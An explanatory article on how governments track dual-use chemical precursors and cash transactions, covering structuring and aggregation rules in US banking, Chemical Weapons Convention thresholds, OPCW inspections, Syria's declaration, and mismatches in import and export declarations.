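# Tracking chemical precursors and catching split purchases, from the Chemical Weapons Convention to pseudoephedrine logs and AI chips

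## What precursor controls are and how buyers get round them

A precursor is a chemical used to make another substance. Precursor controls are the laws and treaties governments use to track ordinary chemicals that can also be used to make illegal drugs or chemical weapons. The controls aim to prevent diversion, in which goods that were lawfully made or sold are put to a forbidden use.

Most of the international system rests on two treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, use and transfer of chemical weapons. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. According to OPCW (2005), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is responsible for verifying that existing weapons are destroyed and that nobody makes new ones.

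The corresponding treaty for drugs is the 1988 United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Under article 12, governments monitor international trade in the precursors listed in Table I and Table II.

Neither treaty bans precursors outright, because many legitimate products depend on them. Chemicals on the second and third schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are also used in pesticides, medicines, plastics, inks and paints, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Drug precursors are also traded in large quantities. In 2024, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how states carry out the drug treaties, followed nearly 28,000 shipments of them through its online notification system, totalling 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres.

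So governments monitor the trade instead of ending it, and every system for doing this has four parts. The first is a list of controlled goods. The second is a threshold, the quantity above which a duty to declare, report, license or refuse applies, so that a school laboratory doesn't face the same paperwork as a chemical plant. The third is a record kept by sellers, buyers or states. The fourth is someone to check the record, because collecting forms does not stop anyone unless they are read.

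The list, the record and the checker worked together in March 2025, when advance notice of an export allowed governments to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor from being diverted, according to the United Nations. States had put the chemical under the 1988 Convention only in December 2024, and before then any advance notice would have been voluntary. Three tons is roughly one ten-thousandth of the tonnage that passed through the notification system in 2024, which gives some idea of how little of what checkers review needs to be stopped.

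A buyer can avoid attention by going round the list of controlled goods or by staying under the threshold. Going round the list means replacing a controlled good with an uncontrolled one that serves the same purpose. In its report for 2018, INCB saw overall improvement in preventing the diversion of Table I and Table II chemicals. Its main concern was chemicals on neither table, including "designer" precursors that makers develop to escape the controls. Substitution is hard to prevent partly because authorities often list a substance only after finding it in illicit manufacture, as INCB observed in its report for 2021, and the makers can then easily switch to a close chemical relative.

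Smurfing is splitting one large purchase among many buyers or occasions so that each purchase stays below the threshold quantity that triggers the duty. The word and some of the oldest attempts to deal with the practice come from American banking.

### Smurfing in the banks

In 1970 Congress passed a law requiring banks to report large cash transactions to the government, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Money launderers responded by sending couriers from bank to bank with sums just below it. The couriers became known as smurfs, after the small blue cartoon characters who appear in large groups.

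The dictionary entry for *smurfing* on the website of *A Way with Words*, a radio programme about language, quotes a March 1985 *Business Week* report on smurfs, the people who split up deposits for money launderers. Tellers had grown suspicious of deposits just under $10,000, so launderers were cutting them to $7,000 and even $5,000. The smurfs liked districts where several banks stood close together, and a federal prosecutor in Florida thought there was very little smurfing in New York City because the lines at banks were too long.

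Splitting a transaction into smaller pieces takes more labour. Depositing $100,000 takes eleven trips at up to $9,900 each, and twenty at $5,000.

Congress made the splitting itself a crime in October 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 USC 5324) bars anyone from structuring a transaction with one or more banks to evade the report, or from helping or trying to do so. The wording does not require that the money come from a crime. An offender faces up to five years in prison, or up to ten if he breaks another federal law in the process or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

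The Treasury followed in 1987 with an aggregation rule, which adds separate transactions together before comparing them with the threshold. Under the current version in the online federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000, either in or out, during one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one bank.

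Each measure covers a gap in the other. The aggregation rule applies only within a single bank, so a courier can deposit $9,000 at each of four banks in one morning, $36,000 in all, and no bank has a second deposit to add to the first. The criminal offence covers deposits spread across banks, but a prosecutor has to prove what the courier intended.

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, examined how well cash reporting has worked. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of them in the main government database.

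That sounds damning, though the figure leaves out searches in agencies' own systems, and investigators use the reports mostly as an archive in which to look up a name. An estimated 91 percent of agencies called them important to investigations or prosecutions. (Most also told GAO that they could have managed with other sources.)

Officials at most of the agencies that GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know about the cash-reporting threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many of them thought this made the criminals easier to catch. A bank that suspects a customer of splitting transactions to stay below the threshold, known as structuring, has to file a separate suspicious activity report. Financial institutions flagged more than 900,000 instances of structuring in such reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. A threshold can therefore produce leads even when few offenders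 cross it, provided that someone at the counter is watching for splitting.

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO put the equivalent in 2023 at about $72,880, and calculated that a threshold that rose with prices would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

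In the same month, FinCEN renewed an order that has the opposite effect. Currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses in certain ZIP codes of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Refissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

Moving $50,000 without triggering a report takes five deposits of exactly $10,000 under the ordinary rule and at least fifty-one smaller ones under the border order. But the border order also produces a great many reports on people cashing their wages.

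### What gets added up

A threshold means little until the people who write the rule have settled which purchases to add together. Take an invented rule under which a chemical seller must report any sale above 100 kilograms. Anna owns two companies, A and B, and four purchases of 60 kilograms take place:

- On Monday Anna buys for company A at the seller's north branch.
- On Monday Carl, an employee, buys for company B at the south branch.
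- On Monday Ben, Anna's husband, buys in his own name at the north branch.
- On Tuesday Anna buys for company A again at the north branch.

| What the seller adds up | Largest total | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each sale stands alone | 60 kg | No |
| Same person at the counter, one day | 60 kg | No |
| Same company, one day | 60 kg | No |
| Same company, one week | 120 kg | Yes |
| Same owner, one day, each branch separately | 60 kg | No |
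| Same owner, one day, all branches | 120 kg | Yes |
| Same household, one day | 120 kg | Yes |
| Household and its companies, one week, all branches | 240 kg | Yes |

The threshold is 100 kilograms in every row. The total also depends on which products the rule covers. If it covered only the pure chemical, and Ben's drum held a ready-made cleaner containing 60 kilograms of it, the drum would not count and the household's total for Monday would fall back to 60 kilograms.

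Each wider rule also requires more of the seller. Adding up purchases by person requires an identity check, adding them up by owner requires knowing who owns the company, and adding them up across branches requires a shared record.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the cash-reporting system, addressed the same problem for banks in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). If a man deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and $6,000 into his employer's later that day, and the bank knows he made both deposits, it must report $11,000, even though the money belongs to two different parties.

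It is harder to decide when to combine deposits from different companies. Under the guidance, a bank should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, and should not add their cash together merely because one person owns them both. The presumption no longer applies if the facts show otherwise, for example if the businesses share staff and an address, or if one company's account is repeatedly used to pay the other's bills. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B share an owner and an address and continually mix their funds. If an employee of one deposits $6,000 and an employee of the other deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report $11,000.

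An owner can exploit this by giving two companies separate addresses, staff and accounts. The companies then look independent to the bank, which has to judge from what it learns in the ordinary course of business. A seller of export-controlled AI chips faces much the same problem when a buyer spreads an order over several companies.

Even the simplest version, adding up transactions by person, is unclear in practice. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed recorded who carried out every cash transaction, and some did so starting at low amounts such as $500. Three large banks read the rules differently and did not collect this information below $10,000. These banks often cannot tell when one courier makes three deposits below that amount into three accounts.

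Combining too many transactions in one report can also cause problems. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and some federal officials complained that big consolidated reports can lump unrelated transactions together and hide the money trail.

### The calendar window

Time is the easiest of these dimensions to exploit, because people know when the limit resets. The bank rule applies only to cash totals above $10,000 in one business day. A customer can deposit $10,000 on Monday afternoon and another $10,000 on Tuesday morning, less than a day later, without the bank having to file a cash report.

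The trick still works when the limit covers a longer period. Under a monthly limit, a buyer can purchase January's full allowance on 31 January and February's on 1 February.

The regulation deals with one version of this by treating deposits made at night, or over a weekend or holiday, as received on the next business day. Saturday, Sunday and Monday therefore form a single window, but Monday and Tuesday still count as separate days.

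The usual fix is a rolling window, where the seller checks a fixed number of hours or days back from each new purchase. In 2020, FinCEN proposed one that would have required a report when certain digital-currency transactions totaled more than $10,000 within 24 hours. It withdrew the proposal on 5 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026).

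A rolling window stops a buyer from purchasing one allowance just before midnight and another just after. It does much less to stop a patient buyer, who can still purchase one allowance per period indefinitely.

Such a buyer appears in a Treasury ruling of June 1988, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 103*. A teller notices that the same person comes in each day and pays cash for between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's checks. His purchases never total more than $10,000 in one business day, but over a five-day week they come to between $45,000 and $49,500. A 24-hour rolling window would catch him only if he arrived a little earlier than the day before. His repeated attempts to use different tellers gave the teller a better clue.

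A weekly window would flag him, but it would also flag a grocer who banks $3,000 of takings every day. Food shops, restaurants and petrol stations are already the industries named most often in cash reports, and GAO found that investigators open reports on them at a lower rate than other reports.

US regulations set the time window differently for cash and similar instruments crossing the border. A person must report moving more than $10,000 "at one time", which the eCFR defines as on one calendar day or, if the purpose is to evade the report, on one or more days. An official can therefore add up amounts moved on different days only after establishing that the purpose was to evade the report.

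## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declared plants and inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 states report on their own chemical industries, and the treaty's verification body, the OPCW, inspects a small share of the plants. As with cash deposits, much depends on what is added up, which here can be the output of one plant, one site or a whole country.

The convention divides plants into four classes. Three correspond to its schedules of chemicals, and the fourth covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals.

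Schedule 1 holds chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and that have very few peaceful uses. Laboratories that monitor shellfish for paralytic poisoning calibrate their tests with one of them, saxitoxin, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Schedule 2 covers precursors, and a few toxic chemicals, that have commercial uses but that industry does not make in large quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into water-based inks, dyes and some resins. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as triethanolamine, an ingredient of some shampoos and bubble baths.

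The fourth class, officially called "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make discrete organic chemicals, which means roughly any single, identifiable carbon compound. A factory that synthesises 300 tonnes of aspirin a year belongs in this class. Inspectors care more about the equipment than the aspirin, because some plants of this kind could also make chemicals for weapons. At the end of 2024, 4,617 of the 5,502 declarable facilities were in this class (OPCW, 2025).

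### The thresholds

The thresholds are in the Verification Annex, the part of the treaty that governs declarations and inspections. All quantities below are per calendar year.

| Class | Declare above | Routine inspection above | Counted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, research and medical laboratories | 100 g | Every declared facility | Each facility |
| Schedule 2, the chemical BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | Each plant |
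| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Each plant |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Each plant |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Each plant to declare, the whole site to inspect |
| Other facilities, organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | The whole site |
| Other facilities, organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Each plant |

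Schedule 1 is also the only class with ceilings. For all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, a state may make at most one tonne a year and hold at most one tonne at any time. A single research or medical laboratory may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. Because the one-tonne ceilings apply to the whole country, a government can't avoid them by spreading production over more laboratories.

The other thresholds apply to plants or sites. A plant is a fairly self-contained building or area with its own production equipment. A plant site is everything under one management in one place, and it may include several plants. Three aspirin plants that share a site and make 80 tonnes each have to declare, because their combined output under the annex is 240 tonnes, which is over the limit. For Schedules 2 and 3, declaration is required only if at least one plant crosses the threshold by itself. However,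 Schedule 3 production is added up across the site to determine whether inspectors may visit.

The classes also differ in which activities count. A plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount in any of the past three years, or expects to in the next one. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a company that buys hundreds of tonnes of a chemical and uses them itself has nothing to declare under the treaty, although national law may require more. This is a large gap in a system for catching diversion, because the buyer is often the party worth watching. The trade figures that states also file fill part of it.

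The Schedule 2 threshold for routine inspection is ten times the threshold for declaration. At the end of 2024, 228 of the 457 declarable sites handled too little to be subject to routine inspection.

### From the plant to The Hague

A hypothetical dye works with a single plant used 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. Because that is more than one tonne, the company reports it to the National Authority, the government office that each member state must set up to deal with the treaty. The office combines the dye works' figures with those of other companies and adds the country's total imports and exports of each scheduled chemical. It sends this declaration to the OPCW in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. In the autumn it files another declaration, covering the plants' planned activities for the coming year.

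OPCW staff compare exporters' trade figures with importers', and the two often disagree. The dye works' 14 tonnes is above the 10-tonne threshold, so the plant goes on the list of sites open to inspection.

The company never reports to the OPCW directly. If its managers don't know the rule, or the National Authority is careless, the dye works isn't on the list. Many governments also declare late. Of the 102 states that declared their past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline.

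### From the list to the report

OPCW staff choose which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by assessing the risk each one poses. They choose Schedule 3 sites and other facilities by random draw. Some sites belong to more than one class. If inspectors have already visited such a site under one class, it counts as inspected in the draw, so it should be selected less often.

Suppose the dye works is chosen for inspection. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site. The company briefs the inspectors, who then walk through the plant and compare its production and stock records with the declaration. They are mainly looking for Schedule 1 chemicals, which should not be there, and for signs that thiodiglycol has been diverted from dye production. They can take samples, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 plant or other facility, the minimum notice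 is 120 hours and the inspection can last up to 24 hours.

Afterwards the team reviews its preliminary findings with the company and government officials. The inspectors have ten days to write their report, which must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days, along with any comments from the government. If the report contains "uncertainties", in the treaty's language, the Director-General must ask the state to clear them up. Any that remain go to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states.

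### Two hundred inspections a year

OPCW inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 industrial facilities open to inspection in 2024. In 2025 they also visited 200, across 39 states, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The last column of the table shows how long it would take to visit every site in a class at the 2024 pace.

| Class | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 | Years to visit every site |
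|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 49 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 10 | 37 |
| Other facilities | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 130 | 32 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 (4%) | 200 | 25 |

Inspection effort roughly matches the danger. A Schedule 2 inspection in 2024 took 18 inspector days on average, more than twice as many as an inspection of one of the other facilities. Schedule 3 sites are an exception, because they make chemicals on a weapons list but were slightly less likely to be inspected than the other facilities, such as aspirin factories.

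None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with an uncertainty on record. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. In three cases the team travelled to a plant and found that it was not subject to inspection, because of an error in its declaration.

A year without uncertainties would be expected if the world's declared chemical industry were honest, but also if short visits, days after a warning, rarely caught anyone, and the figures can't show which explanation is right. Only six of the inspections included sampling and analysis, so nearly all the conclusions rest on what inspectors saw in the plant and read in its records. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that declarations are often incomplete and that a visit is a good way to find this out.

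The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The OPCW did no sampling in 2021 or 2022. It planned 210 inspections for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. But by March 2026, the Director-General was telling the Council that the year's plan might not be feasible, given rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several states.

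### What the treaty bans, listed or not

The schedules determine which plants have to report, but the ban covers much more than the scheduled chemicals. Article II of the treaty defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical or precursor, unless the person who has it intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

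The second half of the test is there because intentions are hard to prove. A waterworks has an obvious reason to keep chlorine. An air base with cylinders of it stacked beside the helicopters does not, and the amount and location would count as evidence of intent even if nobody confessed.

Chlorine is on none of the schedules and isn't an organic chemical, so a factory that makes nothing else falls outside even the fourth class and isn't subject to routine inspection. The ban still applied when chlorine was used as a weapon in Syria's civil war. In July 2020 the Executive Council asked the Syrian government to declare its remaining chemical weapons within 90 days. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the request covered sarin, its precursors and "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". That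 wording excludes chlorine meant for permitted uses such as water treatment. Syria completed none of the measures by the deadline.

In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. An earlier OPCW mission had identified the cylinder as an industrial chlorine cylinder. The general purpose criterion allowed investigators to call this a chemical attack under the treaty, but it gave nobody a way to detect the cylinder before it was used, and the finding came more than nine years after the attack.

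A second test came in 2018, when one of the nerve agents known as Novichoks killed Dawn Sturgess in England. The British government holds Russia responsible, which Russia denies. Novichoks were on no schedule at the time, but using one to kill was already illegal under Article II. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add several families of nerve agents, including Novichoks, to Schedule 1, the first change they had ever made to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020 and brought these chemicals under the one-tonne ceilings, the declarations and the limits on transfers.

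The new entries were out of date within months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and that October the OPCW reported that the substance in his blood resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. Makers of illegal drugs also stay ahead of the precursor tables by using unlisted chemicals, which may be legal to sell. But a poison used as a weapon is a chemical weapon even if it isn't in the schedules.

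Navalny died in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments said their investigations had found epibatidine, a toxin that is on no schedule, in samples from his body. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, wherever it comes from. The law is clear on this point, but enforcing a ban based on purpose requires someone to discover the purpose, and most of the OPCW's routine work starts from lists of chemicals.

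### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme at 26 locations. According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), more than 1,300 tons of chemicals left the country for destruction, and by January 2016 OPCW staff had verified that everything Syria had declared was gone. They could never verify that the declaration was complete.

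Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, and under questioning the Assad government amended it 20 times by the end of 2024. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six more warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. OPCW staff had raised 26 formal issues with the declaration since 2014, and 19 of them were still open in May 2026.

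Syria's declaration covered weapons, which the treaty handles separately from the yearly reports on industry, and inspectors there had much stronger powers than they would at a dye works. The Council had authorized them to inspect two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre twice a year each, with access to every room of every building and the right to take samples. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of these sites. They were still asking for an explanation on a visit in November 2024, when they received no new technical information.

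The Assad government fell the following month. OPCW staff now had information on more than 100 further locations that might have been involved in the programme, about four times the number originally declared. They began visiting these sites in March 2025 and had reached more than 20 by May 2026. The new authorities also handed over 37 boxes of documents, and former weapons experts agreed to interviews.

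In May 2026 OPCW staff reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports that the Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, and said they had detained 18 people with alleged links to the programme. Syria destroyed at least 42 bombs that August, its first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

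Even a willing government can lose track of what it has. Former experts had told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and OPCW staff had asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and ended up at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them.

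Ten years of questions and site visits had usefully established that Syria's declaration was false, but the bombs were found only after a change of government. Routine industry inspectors are in a weaker position than the teams in Syria were, because they choose plants from a list that governments write. A plant that isn't on the list can't be selected, however many inspections the OPCW carries out.

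### The inspection nobody has asked for

The treaty also allows inspections of sites that are not on any list. A member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on the other's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members), which makes this a very strong power on paper.

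No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the convention took effect. OPCW staff practise for such inspections in exercises.

The reluctance is probably rational for each government individually. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it invites an accusation in return. If the inspectors arrive after the evidence has gone, the result comes close to clearing the accused state. But as long as no government requests an inspection, a state with a hidden site has little to fear from this part of the treaty.

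The OPCW can't fill the gap by itself. When the Director-General spoke to the Council in March 2026 about allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, he said his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and that the matter was up to the member states.

### What routine inspections are for

One reply to this is that routine inspections were never meant to uncover secret weapons programmes. The OPCW's Deputy Director-General described the purpose of verification more modestly in OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), as "promoting confidence in compliance with the Convention". On this view, inspections let a government show its neighbours that its dye works makes dye, and make it risky to use the plant for anything else. A government that wants weapons then has to build a separate, hidden plant, which costs more and involves more people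 who might one day talk, as Syria's experts eventually did.

The strength of the deterrent depends on the class of site. If all sites in a class were equally likely to be inspected each year, then at the 2024 pace a Schedule 2 site would have about an 87 percent chance of at least one inspection in ten years. A plant in the fourth class, such as an aspirin factory, would have about a 27 percent chance. The factory's manager could reasonably expect never to meet an inspector, but a government that planned to misuse the factory would risk much more than a fine.

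The reply seems right, but it also limits what anyone can claim from the results, because clean reports from declared plants are weak evidence about whether a state has weapons elsewhere. A deterrent of this kind also works only if inspections continue, which by November 2026 was in doubt. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Sabrina Dallafior, who had become Director-General in July, told her staff that operational activities would pause in December. She then warned member states that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January 2027 unless the arrears arrived very soon, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации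 с 1 января*.

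## When import and export declarations do not match

OPCW inspectors visit plants, so a company that only buys and sells scheduled chemicals may never be inspected. The treaty also has a check on trade that doesn't require site visits. When one member state exports a scheduled chemical to another, both governments have to report the transfer. If their figures differ, there is a problem with either the shipment or the paperwork.

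Each state annually declares its trade in every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical by partner country, so OPCW staff can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's.

Under the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, a gap between two countries' declarations counts as a transfer discrepancy only if it exceeds the threshold for declaring that chemical, such as one tonne for a Schedule 2 precursor or 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. If country A declares that it exported 80 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to country B, and B declares 55, the 25-tonne gap is too small to be followed up. If B declares 45 tonnes, or nothing, the gap exceeds 30 tonnes and counts as a discrepancy.

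Some tolerance is sensible, but it applies separately to each pair of countries. An exporter's declarations could differ from those of ten partners by 29 tonnes each, or 290 tonnes in all, and none of the differences would count as a discrepancy.

### Five years of mismatches

The figures for 2019 come from *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Those for 2020 to 2022 come from OPCW (2022), OPCW (2023) and OPCW (2024). OPCW published the 2023 figures in November 2025.

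| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Mismatched | Share mismatched | States involved in mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Import and export declarations matched for only 240 of the 807 larger transfers in 2023. Most of the trade by weight is in Schedule 3 chemicals, with about 569,000 tonnes that year, against 9,300 tonnes for Schedule 2. The OPCW's annual reports give the number of mismatches but not the missing tonnage, so a gap of 31 tonnes and a gap of 3,000 tonnes each count as one mismatch in the table.

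Governments' declarations match much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. Both states must notify the OPCW of each transfer at least 30 days beforehand and then declare it after the end of the year. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both states had notified and declared 28. This is partly because a few dozen closely watched shipments are easier to follow than hundreds of thousands of tonnes of industrial chemicals. Matching records of a single known shipment is also much easier than matching two annual totals.

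### Late and missing declarations

Import and export declarations can be compared only when both states file them, and often only one does. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 states met the 31 March 2026 deadline for 2025 declarations, including six that declared they had nothing to report. The year before, 76 states were on time.

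By the end of March 2026, 90 states with something to declare for 2024 had filed their declarations, 21 of them late. Belgium filed on 1 April 2025, one day after the deadline, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year after it.

Another 92 states had filed nothing for 2024 by then. Most may have had nothing to report, since a declaration of no activity is voluntary, according to OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The OPCW cannot tell from a missing declaration whether a country's traders imported nothing or its government never asked them.

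The trade figures suggest that both kinds exist. Declarations for 2023 listed 124 states as buyers or sellers of Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states filed a declaration during 2024. At least 22 states were therefore listed only by their trading partners. Some of these probably traded less than 30 tonnes and did not have to declare. Any larger transfer to a state that doesn't file is automatically a discrepancy.

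Missing declarations can't be the whole explanation, though. The number of states filing rose from 85 in 2023 to 102 in 2024, but the mismatch rate fell by less than one percentage point.

### How honest figures come apart

The OPCW's guidance for officials who have received a letter about a discrepancy describes drafting errors as one of the most frequent causes. A declaration may give litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Commas can also cause discrepancies, because "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others, so two officials can copy the same number correctly but interpret it differently.

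Officials also confuse one scheduled chemical with another. In one of the guidance's examples, country A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of the sixteenth chemical on Schedule 3 to country B. It also exported 11 tonnes of the seventeenth, which it may report as "less than 30 tonnes". B declares imports of 20 tonnes of the sixteenth chemical and 32 tonnes of the seventeenth. The 35-tonne gap for the sixteenth chemical prompts a letter, and A discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were the seventeenth. A corrects its exports to 35 and 31 tonnes, which leaves gaps of 15 tonnes and 1 tonne. The discrepancy is closed because both gaps are below 30 tonnes, although the 15-tonne gap remains unexplained.

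Mixtures cause trouble even when everyone follows the rules. States need not declare mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical, but they may choose a stricter limit. If A counts mixtures above 10 percent and B only those above 30 percent, A may declare exports of 25.8 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor and B imports of 21 tonnes. The gap is 4.8 tonnes, neither side has made an error, and the same thing can happen next year. (An official who counts the weight of the whole mixture, and not just the scheduled chemical in it, has made an error.)

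Some mixtures also have their own registry number. In another example, A declares 58 tonnes of such a mixture, while B declares its two ingredients separately, at 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, which add up to 58. Because the comparison runs chemical by chemical, one correctly reported trade produces three discrepancies.

When a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the declarations do not match in either year, because the exporter counts the cargo in the first year and the importer in the second. Mismatches can also occur when an exporter wrongly names the country where the cargo changed ships instead of the final destination. A government also may not know what passes through a free port or free trade zone on its own territory.

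Finally, officials in both countries may check their records and find no error. The reply form has an option for this, "not identified", which confirms the original figure and leaves the discrepancy unresolved.

### One tonne per company or one tonne per country

In one of the guidance's examples, the declarations differ because of how states apply the declaration threshold, not because of a clerical mistake. The OPCW's rules require a state to add up everything its companies traded in a Schedule 2 precursor and declare the total if it is above one tonne, but some states apply the threshold to each company separately. In the example, country A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes to country B, which declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. The 1.4-tonne gap is large enough to count as a discrepancy.

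Suppose three companies in A exported 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 tonnes, and a single company in B bought it all. Only the first exporter passed one tonne, so it was the only one that had to report under A's law. The second row of the table below shows the guidance's case with this invented split. The other rows change either the rule or the split.

| How the threshold applies | Exports by A's companies | A declares | B declares | Gap |
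|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the country's total in A | 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 t | 2.6 t | 2.6 t | None |
| To each company in A | 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 t | 1.2 t | 2.6 t | 1.4 t |
| To each company in A, more even split | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 t | Nothing | 2.6 t | 2.6 t |
| To each company in A and B, with three importers of the same sizes | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 t | Nothing | Nothing | None |

The last row is the most worrying because 2.6 tonnes of a weapons precursor crossed a border without appearing in either country's figures. Both countries failed to add up the trade, so their declarations agree. A mismatch would at least have shown the OPCW that a transfer took place.

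The guidance's example involves no attempt at evasion. The companies obeyed their national law, but its drafters applied the threshold at the wrong level. A buyer who deliberately split an order among several exporters would produce the same figures, and OPCW staff could not use the declarations to tell the two cases apart. Inspections wouldn't help either, because the guidance assumes that these exporters only trade the chemical, without producing, processing or consuming it, and such traders have no plant to declare.

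### Finding a real diversion among 567 mismatches

If most honest transfers produce a discrepancy, a discrepancy is weak evidence of diversion. Suppose one transfer in a thousand is a diversion, diversions always cause a discrepancy, and 70 percent of honest transfers cause one too. A discrepancy then raises the chance that a transfer is a diversion from 0.1 percent to about 0.14 percent. If only 5 percent of honest transfers caused a discrepancy, the chance would rise to about 2 percent, and OPCW staff would have about 40 cases a year to look into instead of 567.

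The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, but the effect of the mismatch rate doesn't depend on it much. A mismatch makes diversion about 1.4 times as likely as before if the mismatch rate is 70 percent, and nearly 20 times as likely if the rate is 5 percent.

A competent analyst would judge mismatches by their size and pattern. A gap of 1,498.5 tonnes probably comes from a misread decimal comma, while a three-tonne gap in a Schedule 2 precursor deserves more attention if it recurs every year, in the same direction, between the same two countries. OPCW staff also write to both governments, and each discrepancy that is explained makes the remaining ones more informative. How much this helps is hard to judge, because the OPCW reports each year only that the follow-up continues, without giving the number of cases resolved.

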